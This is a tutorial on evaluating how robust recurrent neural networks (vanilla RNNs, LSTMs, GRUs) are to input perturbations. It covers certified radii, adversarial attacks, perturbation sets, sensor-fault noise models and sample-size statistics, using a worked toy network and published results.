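# How to evaluate the robustness of recurrent neural networks to input perturbations

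## What a recurrent network computes and what a robustness test asks of it

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network for sequences, such as sentences, audio recordings or sensor logs. It processes one frame at a time (a frame is the input at one time step, such as a word vector or a set of sensor readings) and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The final answer therefore depends on every frame, though not equally. Because the network applies the same weights at every step, a change to an early frame passes through the same update many times before it reaches the output, and it can fade, persist or grow along the way. A robustness evaluation measures how far the frames can change before the answer becomes wrong.

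In language modelling, recurrent networks have mostly given way to transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate all positions in a text to one another. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) attributes this partly to the transformer's more efficient training. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, and *LLM-as-RNN* (2026) cites this as the reason for a revival of recurrent designs whose computation grows only linearly. These designs include state-space models such as Mamba, which update the state vector with a linear operation. Some current language models combine the two approaches, such as Jamba, which interleaves transformer and Mamba layers (*LiveMem*, 2026).

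RNNs are also of interest in control engineering. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) points out that RNNs and state-space models have the form of discrete-time nonlinear control systems. RNNs can perform some simple state-tracking tasks that state-space models and transformers cannot. They are also used for forecasting. For example, *A Geomechanically-Informed Framework for Wellbore Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses gated recurrent networks to predict the path of a drilled well.

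### The update equations

The plain, or "vanilla", RNN computes its hidden state as

    h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the frame at step t, W and U are weight matrices, b is a bias vector, and tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. The initial state h_0 is usually zero. After the last frame, a classifier computes one score per class as a linear function of the final hidden state and picks the class with the highest score.

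A network with one hidden unit and one number per frame is small enough to check by hand:

    h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t),   h_0 = 0

Suppose the answer is "positive" if h_2 is above 0. On the input (0.4, 0.2), the first step gives h_1 = tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.380, and the second gives h_2 = tanh(0.190 + 0.2) ≈ 0.371, so the answer is "positive".

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add a second vector, the cell state c_t, and control it with gates:

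    i_t = σ(W_i h_(t-1) + U_i x_t + b_i)        input gate
    f_t = σ(W_f h_(t-1) + U_f x_t + b_f)        forget gate
    o_t = σ(W_o h_(t-1) + U_o x_t + b_o)        output gate
    g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t-1) + U_g x_t + b_g)     new content
    c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
    h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sigmoid function σ returns values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory, and one near 0 erases it. An input perturbation can now reach later time steps through both h and c. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) tests an LSTM variant whose gates also take the cell state as an input.

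The gated recurrent unit (GRU) drops the separate cell state and makes do with two gates, an update gate z_t and a reset gate r_t:

    z_t = σ(W_z h_(t-1) + U_z x_t + b_z)
    r_t = σ(W_r h_(t-1) + U_r x_t + b_r)
    n_t = tanh(W_n (r_t ⊙ h_(t-1)) + U_n x_t + b_n)
    h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ n_t

An LSTM sets how much it forgets and how much it adds independently of each other. A GRU's update gate sets both at once, and a GRU has no output gate to hide part of its state. The original GRU applied the reset gate after the multiplication by W_n rather than before it. Chung and colleagues found that both versions performed equally well, but they are different functions, so a proof about one doesn't carry over to the other.

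Gating improves performance on hard sequences. Chung and colleagues compared plain tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs with roughly equal parameter counts. The three performed similarly on polyphonic music. On raw speech with sequences of 8,000 samples, the test loss (lower is better) was 7.62 for the tanh network, 1.26 for the LSTM and 0.88 for the GRU. The LSTM beat the GRU on the shorter speech sequences, so the study didn't settle which of the two is better.

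### How a change travels through time

Unrolling means writing the recurrent network as a feed-forward network with one copy of the cell per time step, all sharing the same weights. Backpropagation through time is ordinary backpropagation on this unrolled network. It starts from the error at the output, moves backwards one copy at a time, multiplying by the local derivatives, and adds up what each copy contributes to the gradient of the shared weights. The backward pass also yields the gradient with respect to each input frame, which many attacks need.

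By the chain rule, the effect of the state at step k on the state at a later step t is a product of Jacobians, that is, matrices of partial derivatives:

    ∂h_t/∂h_k = J_t J_(t-1) ... J_(k+1),   where J_i = diag(1 − h_i²) W

To first order, a small change d to frame k moves h_t by this product times diag(1 − h_k²) U d. Researchers first studied the product because it makes training difficult, with gradients vanishing when it shrinks and exploding when it grows. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly links the product to robustness, since the same Jacobians govern how a perturbation of the hidden state moves forward.

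In the small network, each Jacobian is a single number, 0.5(1 − h_i²). The derivative of h_2 with respect to the second input is 1 − 0.371² ≈ 0.862. With respect to the first input, it is 0.862 × 0.5 × 0.856 ≈ 0.369, less than half as much. No Jacobian can exceed 0.5, so ten more steps would reduce the influence of either input to less than a thousandth of its current value.

In a larger network, whether the product can grow depends on the largest singular value of W. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) derives a sufficient condition for the product to vanish. The paper states the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, but its proof bounds the matrix norm, which is the largest singular value. With tanh, whose slope never exceeds 1, the product shrinks exponentially if that singular value is below 1. With a value above 1,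 the product can grow but doesn't have to, because the factors 1 − h_i² may be small.

A recurrent weight matrix with small eigenvalues can still amplify a perturbation at first if its largest singular value exceeds 1. In a linear network with two hidden units and W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]], both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every perturbation eventually dies out. But a change of 0.01 in the second unit changes the first unit by 0.1 one step later, and the first unit is still off by 0.1 after two steps and 0.075 after three. If the sequence ends there, the network computes its output before most of the decay has happened. Nonlinear networks can also have several stable states, and Pascanu and colleagues show how two nearly identical hidden states on either side of a boundary can end up far apart.

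LSTMs have a long memory because of the direct path from c_(t-1) to c_t, along which the derivative is the forget gate. About 0.5% of a change in the cell state survives 50 steps by this path when the gate value is 0.9, and about 61% when it is 0.99. The design that keeps gradients from vanishing therefore also preserves perturbations. In the diagonal state-space models covered in *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026), each channel has a comparable constant, an eigenvalue exp(−ν + iθ), which shrinks a change in the state by a factor of exp(−ν) per step. Mamba computes its transition parameters from the input, so a perturbed frame can also alter the rate of forgetting.

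### Accuracy is a separate property

Test accuracy doesn't reveal any of this. Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, made the point early for recurrent networks. They trained a vanilla RNN, an LSTM and a GRU to add two numbers, judge the sentiment of film reviews and classify handwritten digits row by row. The LSTM and GRU exceeded 99.8% accuracy on addition and reached 84% and 86% on the reviews. But the learned weight matrices had some unstable eigenvalues, and small changes to the weights could shift the eigenvalues considerably. Rescaling the matrices to restore stability made them even more sensitive.

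Sengupta and Friston perturbed the weights rather than the inputs, so they did not measure how often a changed review or digit gets a wrong label. The digit task also adds little to the argument about high accuracy, because the LSTM failed to converge and the GRU's accuracy stayed around 20%. Their experiments do support the narrower claim that a network can score well while its dynamics are fragile, which is reason enough to test input robustness directly.

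### Local robustness and the minimum adversarial perturbation

A classifier is locally robust at an input X, within a radius ε, if it gives the same answer for X and for every sequence X' with ‖X' − X‖ ≤ ε. These sequences form the perturbation set, whose shape depends on the norm. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l_2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For example, a change of (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.7 in the l_1 norm, 0.5 in the l_2 norm and 0.4 in the l_∞ norm.

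For sequences, an evaluation must also specify whether the radius limits the change to each frame or to the whole sequence. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for certifying recurrent networks, allows each frame to move by up to ε, while other evaluations might cap the change to the whole sequence. These limits can differ a lot in the l_2 norm. If each of 100 frames may move by 0.1, the whole sequence may move by 1.0. In the l_∞ norm, the two limits are the same.

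The minimum adversarial perturbation, r*, is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the network's answer wrong. It is zero if the answer is already wrong. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages r* over the data to score a whole classifier, but a classifier with a high average can still have inputs where r* is close to zero.

For the small network, r* is easy to find. Suppose "positive" is the correct answer and each input may change by up to ε. Raising either input raises h_2, so the worst-case perturbation lowers both by ε. The answer flips when 0.5 tanh(0.4 − ε) + 0.2 − ε reaches 0, which gives r* ≈ 0.266.

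### Three kinds of evidence

Such a shortcut rarely works for realistic networks. Ko and colleagues note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear. Evaluators therefore use random trials, attacks and certificates.

Random trials estimate how often a given kind of noise causes an error by drawing changes from a noise distribution and counting the failures. They can easily miss the worst case. If both changes in the small network are drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3, only about one draw in 140 flips the answer, so a tester who stops after 100 draws has roughly an even chance of seeing no failures. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) starts from the observation that state-of-the-art classifiers also tolerate random noise relatively well but fail under worst-case perturbations, and derives bounds that relate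 this difference to the curvature of the decision boundary.

An attack is a deliberate search for a failing input. Both derivatives in the small network are positive, so an obvious attack is to subtract 0.3 from each input. The resulting input, (0.1, −0.1), gives h_2 ≈ −0.050 and a wrong answer, which proves that r* is at most 0.3. If the attack had failed, it would have proved nothing about r*, because a better search might have succeeded.

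A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the answer. Whatever the inputs, the derivative of h_2 is never more than 0.5 for the first input and 1 for the second. Changes of up to ε in each can therefore lower h_2 by at most 1.5ε, and the answer is safe for any ε below 0.371/1.5 ≈ 0.247. Put together:

    certified radius  ≤   r*    ≤  radius found by attack
         0.247        ≤  0.266  ≤          0.3

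The ordering holds only if all three numbers refer to the same input, norm and perturbation set. A wide gap between the smallest and largest may come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both. *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which presents another certification method, describes a trade-off between exactness and speed in such proofs. Exact methods can recover r* but scale poorly even to medium-sized networks. Faster methods rely on a relaxation, a simpler shape that encloses each nonlinear function, and usually certify a smaller radius than the true one.

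Some published scores resemble certificates but are only estimates. CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), starts from a valid lower bound on r* that depends on the steepest slope near the input, then estimates that slope from samples using extreme value theory. If the estimate is too low, the score can exceed r*. For example, the small network's slopes at the original input add up to 1.231, and dividing 0.371 by that sum suggests a safe radius of 0.30, but the answer already flips at 0.266. CLEVER's developers reported that its scores align well with the distortions that attacks find, whereas *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says its lower-bound estimates are often incorrect. Ko and colleagues, who adapted CLEVER to recurrent networks, list it among the methods that offer no guarantee.

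## Decide which changes to the sequence to test

The same network can look robust or fragile depending on which changes an evaluation allows, so the evaluator should fix the set of allowed changes before running any attack or proof. That set should be based on the faults or adversaries the network will face in use.

### One frame, several or all

The small network from the previous section outputs "positive" for the input sequence (0.4, 0.2). If only the second value can change, the output flips when that value falls by 0.390. If only the first can change, it has to fall by 0.824, because the recurrent weight and the tanh both weaken its effect. If both can change, the output flips when each falls by 0.266.

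Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, define the two sets formally:

    one frame:    every X' that differs from X in a single frame t,
                  with ‖x'_t − x_t‖ ≤ ε
    all frames:   every X' with ‖x'_t − x_t‖ ≤ ε for all t

The all-frame set contains the one-frame set, so a network that is robust to all-frame changes is also robust to one-frame changes, but the reverse may not hold. For example, at a radius of 0.3, the small network is robust when only one of its two inputs can change, but not when both can.

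A one-frame set represents a sensor glitch, a corrupted data packet or a single altered word. Ko and colleagues justify it by arguing that the least noticeable attack on a text may be the one that changes the fewest words. Du and colleagues test single frames for much the same reason. But Zhang and colleagues point out that most practical attacks on text keep changing more words until a combination works, and a one-frame certificate doesn't cover changes to more than one word.

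Some faults affect several frames, such as a radio link that drops out for three frames in a row. A sequence of 100 frames has 98 places for such a burst but 161,700 ways to pick any three frames, so if you know that faults come in bursts, you have far fewer cases to test. An all-frame certificate covers both bursts and scattered faults.

When each frame holds several channels, the evaluator also has to choose which channels can change. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) sort noise in industrial time series by whether it affects one channel or all channels, and one time step or every time step. One bad thermometer reading affects one channel at one step, while a thermometer that has lost its calibration affects one channel at every step. A power surge could disturb all channels at one step, and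 constant electrical interference could disturb all channels at every step. Pal and colleagues describe their method for fully connected and convolutional layers, but the classification concerns only the input, so it also works for recurrent networks.

Du and colleagues used Cert-RNN to compare changes to one frame with changes to all frames. They split images of handwritten digits into 2, 4, 7 or 14 frames and certified vanilla RNNs with 32 or 64 hidden units. For one-frame changes, they computed a bound for every frame and kept the smallest. The table gives the average certified radius in the l_∞ norm, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The first number in each network's name is the number of frames.

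| Network | Pixels per frame | One frame | All frames | All ÷ one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-2-32 | 392 | 0.0157 | 0.0126 | 0.80 |
| RNN-2-64 | 392 | 0.0152 | 0.0130 | 0.86 |
| RNN-4-32 | 196 | 0.0222 | 0.0044 (suspect) | |
| RNN-4-64 | 196 | 0.0056 | 0.0047 | 0.84 |
| RNN-7-32 | 112 | 0.0037 | 0.0044 (suspect) | |
| RNN-7-64 | 112 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.94 |
| RNN-14-32 | 56 | 0.0270 | 0.0127 | 0.47 |
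| RNN-14-64 | 56 | 0.0166 | 0.0074 | 0.45 |

To first order, the ratio in the last column is the most sensitive frame's share of the network's total sensitivity. In the small network, that share is 0.862/1.231 ≈ 0.70, close to the exact ratio of 0.266/0.390 ≈ 0.68. By this approximation, one frame accounts for almost half of the sensitivity of RNN-14-32. If all 14 frames were equally important, each would account for about 7%.

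The one-frame column is a poor guide to which network is more robust. One frame is half the image for RNN-2-32 but a fourteenth for RNN-14-32, so RNN-14-32's larger radius applies to a much smaller part of the image. When all frames can change, the two networks have almost the same radius.

Two of the all-frame entries look like errors. RNN-7-32 has a larger radius for all frames (0.0044) than for one (0.0037), which cannot be true of the exact radii on the same inputs. Certified radii are only lower bounds, so a loose one-frame proof could produce this order, but relaxations normally get looser as the set of allowed perturbations grows. Du and colleagues' table also lists 0.0044 as the standard deviation for this network. For RNN-4-32, it lists 0.0044 as the mean, the standard deviation and the running time in seconds, although the other networks took about 7 to 34 seconds. It is safer to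 use neither entry.

Papers can disagree about which changes a method can handle. Du and colleagues left POPQORN out of this comparison because they considered it unable to handle changes to all frames, but Ko and colleagues derive its bounds for that case. A reader comparing published radii should therefore check which frames were changed in each experiment.

### A limit per frame or over the whole sequence

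A per-frame limit suits a sensor whose readings all have the same tolerance. If an adversary can make only a fixed total amount of change, a limit on the whole sequence fits better. For example, someone may be able to add only so much sound energy to a recording before a listener notices.

For the small network, the smallest total change that flips the answer is 0.356 in the l_2 norm, which lowers the first input by 0.151 and the second by 0.322. In the l_1 norm it is 0.390, all of it in the second input. The per-frame value is 0.266, so the three ways of measuring the change give different results for the same network and input.

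If a network is certified safe when every frame can move by up to ε in the l_2 norm, it is also safe for any change whose total l_2 size is at most ε. Converting in the other direction gives a smaller bound, because a certificate for a total change of ε over T frames guarantees safety only for changes of up to ε/√T in every frame.

The limit can also be absolute or relative. Pal and colleagues perturb each value by a percentage of the actual reading, which suits instruments whose error grows with the signal. In the small network, no relative error below 100% flips the answer, because both inputs stay positive, but an absolute error of 0.266 does. A relative limit also allows no error in a reading of zero, so it is a bad model of a sensor with a constant offset.

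Per-frame limits let each frame change independently, but real errors often persist across frames. Suppose a network responds only to the difference x_2 − x_1. A calibration offset that adds the same amount to both readings has no effect, but independent changes of up to ε can shift the difference by 2ε. A certificate for independent changes still covers the offset, but its radius is smaller than it would need to be for the offset alone. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) certifies networks under a per-frame l_2 limit and lists time-correlated noise among the conditions that could change its reported trade-off between running time and recovered proofs.

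### Raw signal or processed features

Many recurrent networks receive features that another program has computed from the raw signal. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, model this for a flying robot that photographs parts of a map and has to recognise the whole:

    x̃_t = Φ(τ(O_t) + ξ_t)

Here O_t is the camera image at step t, τ distorts it, ξ_t adds noise, and Φ is the image-recognition network that turns the result into the frame x̃_t. The distortion can be a rotation or warp of the image, and the noise can come from clouds, blur or a change in the light. The robot may also drift off its planned route and photograph a neighbouring part of the map.

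In their experiments, however, Liu and colleagues add the deviation after Φ, directly to the features. They guarantee that an LSTM classifies one class of handwritten digits correctly as long as the features move by less than 0.0886. That number can't be converted into an amount of blur or camera rotation without a separate bound on how far Φ moves the features. The choice of norm can also cause errors. Adding ξ to every feature is a change of size ξ if the frame's largest component defines its size, but in the Euclidean norm the size is ξ times the square root of the number of features.

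Preprocessing can magnify an error. If a program estimates speed from two positions measured 0.01 seconds apart, an error of 1 millimetre in each position can change the speed by 0.2 metres per second. Preprocessing can also spread an error over several frames. Speech systems often compute features from overlapping windows, such as 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. Each audio sample then belongs to two or three frames, so any change to the recording affects more than one frame.

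A perturbation set defined on features may therefore contain sequences that no raw signal could produce. A certificate on such a set is still valid for the feature changes it covers, but an attack found in the set may be impossible to carry out. When the fault or adversary acts on the raw signal, the evaluator should treat the preprocessing as part of the network under test. Testing the features directly makes sense when the fault occurs there, for example because of a bug in the feature program or a corrupted link between two devices.

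### Changes in timing

Frames can arrive late, go missing or represent a stretched or compressed version of the signal. Norms that compare values step by step describe such changes badly. If a pulse (0, 0, 1, 0) arrives one step late, as (0, 0, 0, 1), the l_∞ norm of the change is 1, the same as if the pulse had vanished. The l_2 norm is 1.41 for the delay but only 1 for the vanished pulse.

If the input to the small network arrives one step late, the network reads (0, 0.4) instead of (0.4, 0.2). The l_∞ size of that change is 0.4, which is outside the certified radius of 0.247 from the previous section, so the value certificate doesn't cover it. Running the network once on the delayed sequence gives h_2 = 0.380, so the answer stays "positive". Delays of one to ten whole steps produce only ten changed sequences, so an evaluator can test them all.

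When a sample is missing, the result depends on how the system handles the gap. If the second input is lost, for example, the final hidden state is 0.188 when the system substitutes zero, 0.530 when it repeats the last reading, and 0.380 when it skips the step. The test should use the same rule as the deployed system.

Time warping changes the pace of a signal, as when someone speaks faster or a sensor's clock drifts. The set of allowed warps can be defined by giving the changed frame at step t the original signal's value at time w(t), where w never decreases and stays within a fixed number of steps of t. For clock drift, that limit has to grow with the length of the recording, since a clock that runs 1% fast is off by 10 frames after 1,000. Timing and value errors can also occur together, and testing each separately does not cover the combination.

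### Perturbations chosen online

An adversary who interferes with a live signal has to choose each change before the later inputs arrive, while one who alters a stored recording can study all of it first. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin, 2020) describes an attack designed for live signals such as spoken commands. It computes each change from the current input and the hidden states, whereas earlier attacks needed the complete sequence.

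In the small network, the live adversary is at no disadvantage, because lowering both inputs is always the best strategy. The live adversary can be at a disadvantage when a later input can reverse the effect of an earlier one, which can happen in gated networks because they multiply signals together. Suppose the score x_1 x_2 + 0.2 has to stay positive, x_1 is 0, and x_2 is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. An adversary who knows x_2 and can move x_1 by 0.3 can always make the score negative. A live adversary who doesn't yet know x_2 has to guess which way to move x_1, and fails half the time.

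The restriction limits how the adversary chooses from the perturbation set but doesn't change the set, so a certificate for the whole set also covers live adversaries. An attack that uses the complete sequence may achieve more than a live adversary could. If the threat is live, Deka and colleagues' setting is therefore the more realistic test.

### The correct answer must stay the same

A changed answer is an error only if the correct answer stays the same. Suppose the small network's task is to report whether the two inputs have a positive sum. Lowering both by ε leaves a sum of 0.6 − 2ε, which stays positive until ε reaches 0.3. The network's answer flips at 0.266, so it is wrong between 0.266 and 0.3 and correct again beyond 0.3.

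Changing a single symbol in text, program code or DNA can change its meaning, so evaluators can't assume, as they usually do with image classifiers, that a small enough change preserves the label. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by choosing tasks where a machine can work out the correct label of any string. They trained networks to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that obey simple rules known as the Tomita grammars. A deterministic finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, determines whether the string obeys the rule. They measured the size of a change by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

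One of the rules forbids three 0s in a row. The string 1001 obeys it, and so does 1011, which is one substitution away. A network that accepts 1001 but rejects 1011 has made an error. Inserting another 0 into 1001 gives 10001, which breaks the rule, so the network should change its answer. Wang and colleagues count a failure only if the automaton gives both strings the same label and the network does not.

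They used three of the seven grammars and allowed one edit. In the other four, almost every edit to a valid string makes it invalid, so there is hardly anything to test. For example, if the rule requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, any single edit breaks it.

The networks had learned from short strings, and the test used strings of 200 symbols that both the network and the automaton classified correctly. Such a string has at most 602 neighbours at a distance of one edit, few enough to check them all. Across five types of network and three grammars, the share of strings with no failing neighbour was between 0.96 and 1.00, except that the vanilla RNN scored about 0.04 on valid strings of the grammar in which an even number of 0s must follow any odd run of 1s. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with long strings. That makes the score hard to interpret as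 sensitivity to edits, since a network that misclassifies many long strings will have failing neighbours almost everywhere. Anyone who reuses the published algorithm should also correct its last step, which divides the number of failures by the length of the strings instead of by the number of strings tested. As published, the formula could not produce a score of 0.04 for 100 strings of length 200.

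Wang and colleagues suggest extracting an automaton from a trained network when the true rule is unknown. Relying on that automaton for correct labels is risky. On that same grammar, only half of the attempts recovered the right automaton, even with the type of network that gave the most reliable extractions. An automaton extracted from the network under test may also have the same mistakes as the network, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that either is correct.

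Most real tasks have no automaton to label the changed inputs, so an evaluator can ask people to label a sample of them or run the changed conditions through a simulator. The evaluator can also check the test data for pairs of inputs that have different correct labels and are no more than 2ε apart. The point halfway between two such inputs lies within ε of both, so no classifier can be robust to changes of size ε at both inputs.

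The definition of an error should also reflect which mistakes matter. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a case study from the space sector, grades anomalies by urgency. It first requires the exact class to stay the same, then runs a second analysis that ignores urgency and looks for anomalies classified as normal. When the output is a number, such as a battery's state of charge, there is no label to preserve, so Pal and colleagues require the output to stay within a permitted band around the correct value.

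### Setting the radius

For sensor errors, the evaluator can take the radius from the sensor's data sheet and convert it into the units the network uses. If a thermometer is accurate to ±0.5 °C and the preprocessing divides temperatures by their standard deviation of 8 °C, the radius is 0.5/8 = 0.0625. The same radius on a pressure channel with a standard deviation of 20 kPa would allow errors of 1.25 kPa, regardless of the pressure sensor's accuracy. Each channel therefore needs its own radius. Alternatively, the evaluator can divide each channel's change by its sensor's accuracy, so that a radius of 1 corresponds to the largest error within specification on every channel.

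Data sheets often describe a new sensor in good conditions, while logs that compare the sensor with a more accurate instrument show the errors it makes in service. If the radius covers 99% of individual readings in these logs and errors are independent, about 63% of 100-frame sequences will contain at least one larger error. To cover 99% of sequences, the radius has to cover about 99.99% of readings. It is easier to record the largest error in each logged sequence and set the radius to the 99th percentile of those errors, which also works when errors are correlated.

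No data sheet specifies how much an adversary can change the input, so the limit has to come from what the adversary can physically do or from what would reveal the attack. For example, if the system rejects any reading that differs from a backup sensor's by more than 2 °C, larger changes to that channel don't need to be tested as attacks.

A radius with no such basis is hard to interpret. The 0.0157 for RNN-2-32 is meaningful because it equals 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. For a vanilla RNN that classifies film reviews, Du and colleagues certify an average radius of 0.0207, measured on word vectors. This larger radius doesn't show that the review network is more robust, because the two scales are unrelated. Words are also isolated points in the vector space, so a region of that size may contain no word other than the original.

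The choice of radius can decide which model performs better, so an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results could favour either one. Liu and colleagues compared an LSTM trained under a stability constraint with an unconstrained one. Below the guaranteed radius of 0.0886, the constrained network made no errors, while the unconstrained one had already begun to fail. From about 0.2 upwards, the unconstrained network was more accurate.

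## Measure the response to random noise and sensor faults

Testing with random noise is the easiest way to measure robustness, because the evaluator only needs to run the network. The result is a failure rate under one distribution of input changes, so the evaluator has to decide how likely each change is as well as how large it can be.

### Choose the noise model

The default is usually additive Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed error to every reading. It models a noisy sensor reasonably well, but not one that sticks or drops out. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) derived eight fault scenarios from studies of real sensor failures and used them to test forecasting models, including a GRU. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) tested recurrent classifiers with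 simpler noise. The table lists the main options, with z_t denoting a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.

| Noise or fault | Changed reading | Range tested | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | x_t + σ z_t | σ up to 1 | Windmann and colleagues |
| Multiplicative | x_t (1 + σ z_t) | σ from 0.4 to 1.2 | Lim and colleagues |
| Salt-and-pepper | the minimum or maximum value, with total probability α | α from 0.03 to 0.1 | Lim and colleagues |
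| Spike | x_t + b at a single step | b up to 7.5 | Windmann and colleagues |
| Constant offset | x_t + b at every step | b up to 0.75 | Windmann and colleagues |
| Stuck sensor | the last valid reading, repeated | up to the whole window | Windmann and colleagues |
| Missing data | the last valid reading, on all channels at once | up to half the window | Windmann and colleagues |

Windmann and colleagues express σ and b in units of each channel's standard deviation. They chose the upper limits as stress levels for comparing datasets, not as estimates of field conditions, so an evaluator with a particular sensor in mind should replace them. They call the constant offset "drift", but a ramp such as x_t + b t/T is more realistic for a sensor that drifts slowly.

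Noise can also be correlated in time. A simple model makes each error depend on the one before:

    n_t = ρ n_(t-1) + σ √(1 − ρ²) z_t,   n_1 = σ z_1

The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and approach a constant offset when ρ is close to 1. Their standard deviation is σ in either case, so an evaluator can vary the correlation without changing the size of the noise.

Correlation makes a big difference in the small network from the first section, h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t) with the input (0.4, 0.2). Suppose each input receives an independent error, d_1 or d_2, drawn uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. The answer flips when

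    d_2 < −0.2 − 0.5 tanh(0.4 + d_1)

This happens only in one corner of the square of possible errors, where d_1 is below about −0.197 and d_2 is below about −0.25. The corner's area is 0.00256 and the square's is 0.36, so about 0.7% of draws flip the answer. If both inputs receive the same error, the answer flips whenever that error is below −0.266, which is 5.6% of the time. Each reading has the same error distribution in both cases, but the failure rate is eight times as high when the error is shared.

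The effect grows with the length of the sequence. If 100 frames influence the output equally and in the same direction, independent errors mostly cancel, and their combined effect is 10 times that of an error in one frame. A shared offset has 100 times the effect of an error in one frame, as much as an adversary could achieve with errors of that size. But if the network responds to differences between frames, a shared offset cancels out, as in the previous section.

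An evaluator who has logs of the sensor's real errors can add stretches of them to clean test sequences instead of choosing a formula for the noise. This preserves both the correlation between errors over time and the occasional large error. But a short log contains few independent stretches and may contain none of the rare faults.

### Run the sweep

The evaluator runs the test at increasing severities, from zero until the network is clearly failing. The run at zero should reproduce the ordinary test accuracy, so a mismatch points to a mistake in the test code. When comparing several models, it helps to give them all the same test sequences and noise draws, so that a lucky draw doesn't favour one of them.

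More noise draws give a more precise failure rate for one trained network, but they don't show how much that rate would change if someone retrained the network from a different random seed. To make a claim about an architecture, the evaluator needs to test several trained models. If ten models have accuracies with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points at some noise level, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±2.9 points. The error curve should show that interval at every severity.

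Lim and colleagues followed much of this procedure. They trained each model with ten seeds and averaged the accuracy at each noise level. Their noisy RNN receives random noise in its hidden state during training but not at test time. They compared it with the Lipschitz RNN, which is the same network trained without noise, and with the antisymmetric RNN, the coupled oscillatory RNN (coRNN) and the exponential RNN, which has orthogonal recurrent weights. All the models had 128 hidden units.

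One task was to classify handwritten digits from 784 pixels, read one at a time. A second version put the pixels in a fixed random order. The table gives the accuracy in percent under additive Gaussian noise for the noisy RNN trained at the higher of two noise levels.

| Model | Ordered, clean | Ordered, σ = 0.1 | Ordered, σ = 0.3 | Scrambled, clean | Scrambled, σ = 0.1 | Scrambled, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
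| Antisymmetric RNN | 97.5 | 45.7 | 17.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 81.9 |
| coRNN | 99.1 | 96.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 | 65.1 | 29.1 |
| Exponential RNN | 96.7 | 86.7 | 33.3 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| Lipschitz RNN | 99.2 | 98.4 | 47.1 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Noisy RNN | 99.1 | 98.9 | 73.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.4 |

Clean accuracy poorly predicts the other results in the table. On ordered pixels, the coRNN and the noisy RNN have the same clean accuracy but differ by 41 points at σ = 0.3. Pixel order also affects robustness, and the direction of the effect depends on the model. At σ = 0.1, the antisymmetric RNN loses more than half its accuracy on ordered pixels and almost none on scrambled ones, while the coRNN does much better on ordered pixels than on scrambled ones.

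Changing the type of noise can also reverse a ranking, so testing with only one type can mislead. Lim and colleagues trained the same designs to tell normal from abnormal heartbeats in recordings of 140 steps. At a noise level of 1.2, the coRNN beat the antisymmetric RNN under additive noise, 87.2% to 77.0%, but lost under multiplicative noise, 78.4% to 91.2%.

The best evidence for training with noise is the comparison between the noisy RNN and the Lipschitz RNN, because they have the same architecture. Lim and colleagues chose their training noise levels to balance accuracy and robustness, whereas the rival models used their developers' recommended settings on the digit tasks. The noisy RNN also lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy on scrambled pixels. The experiments included no LSTMs or GRUs, so they don't show how much those networks would gain from training with noise.

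### When no failure appears

At the small network's failure rate of 0.7%, 100 independent draws all leave the answer unchanged about 49% of the time. The tester needs about 420 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A clean run still limits how high the failure rate can be. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

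    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If any trials fail, the tester can use an exact binomial interval instead. For example, 7 failures in 1,000 trials give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%.

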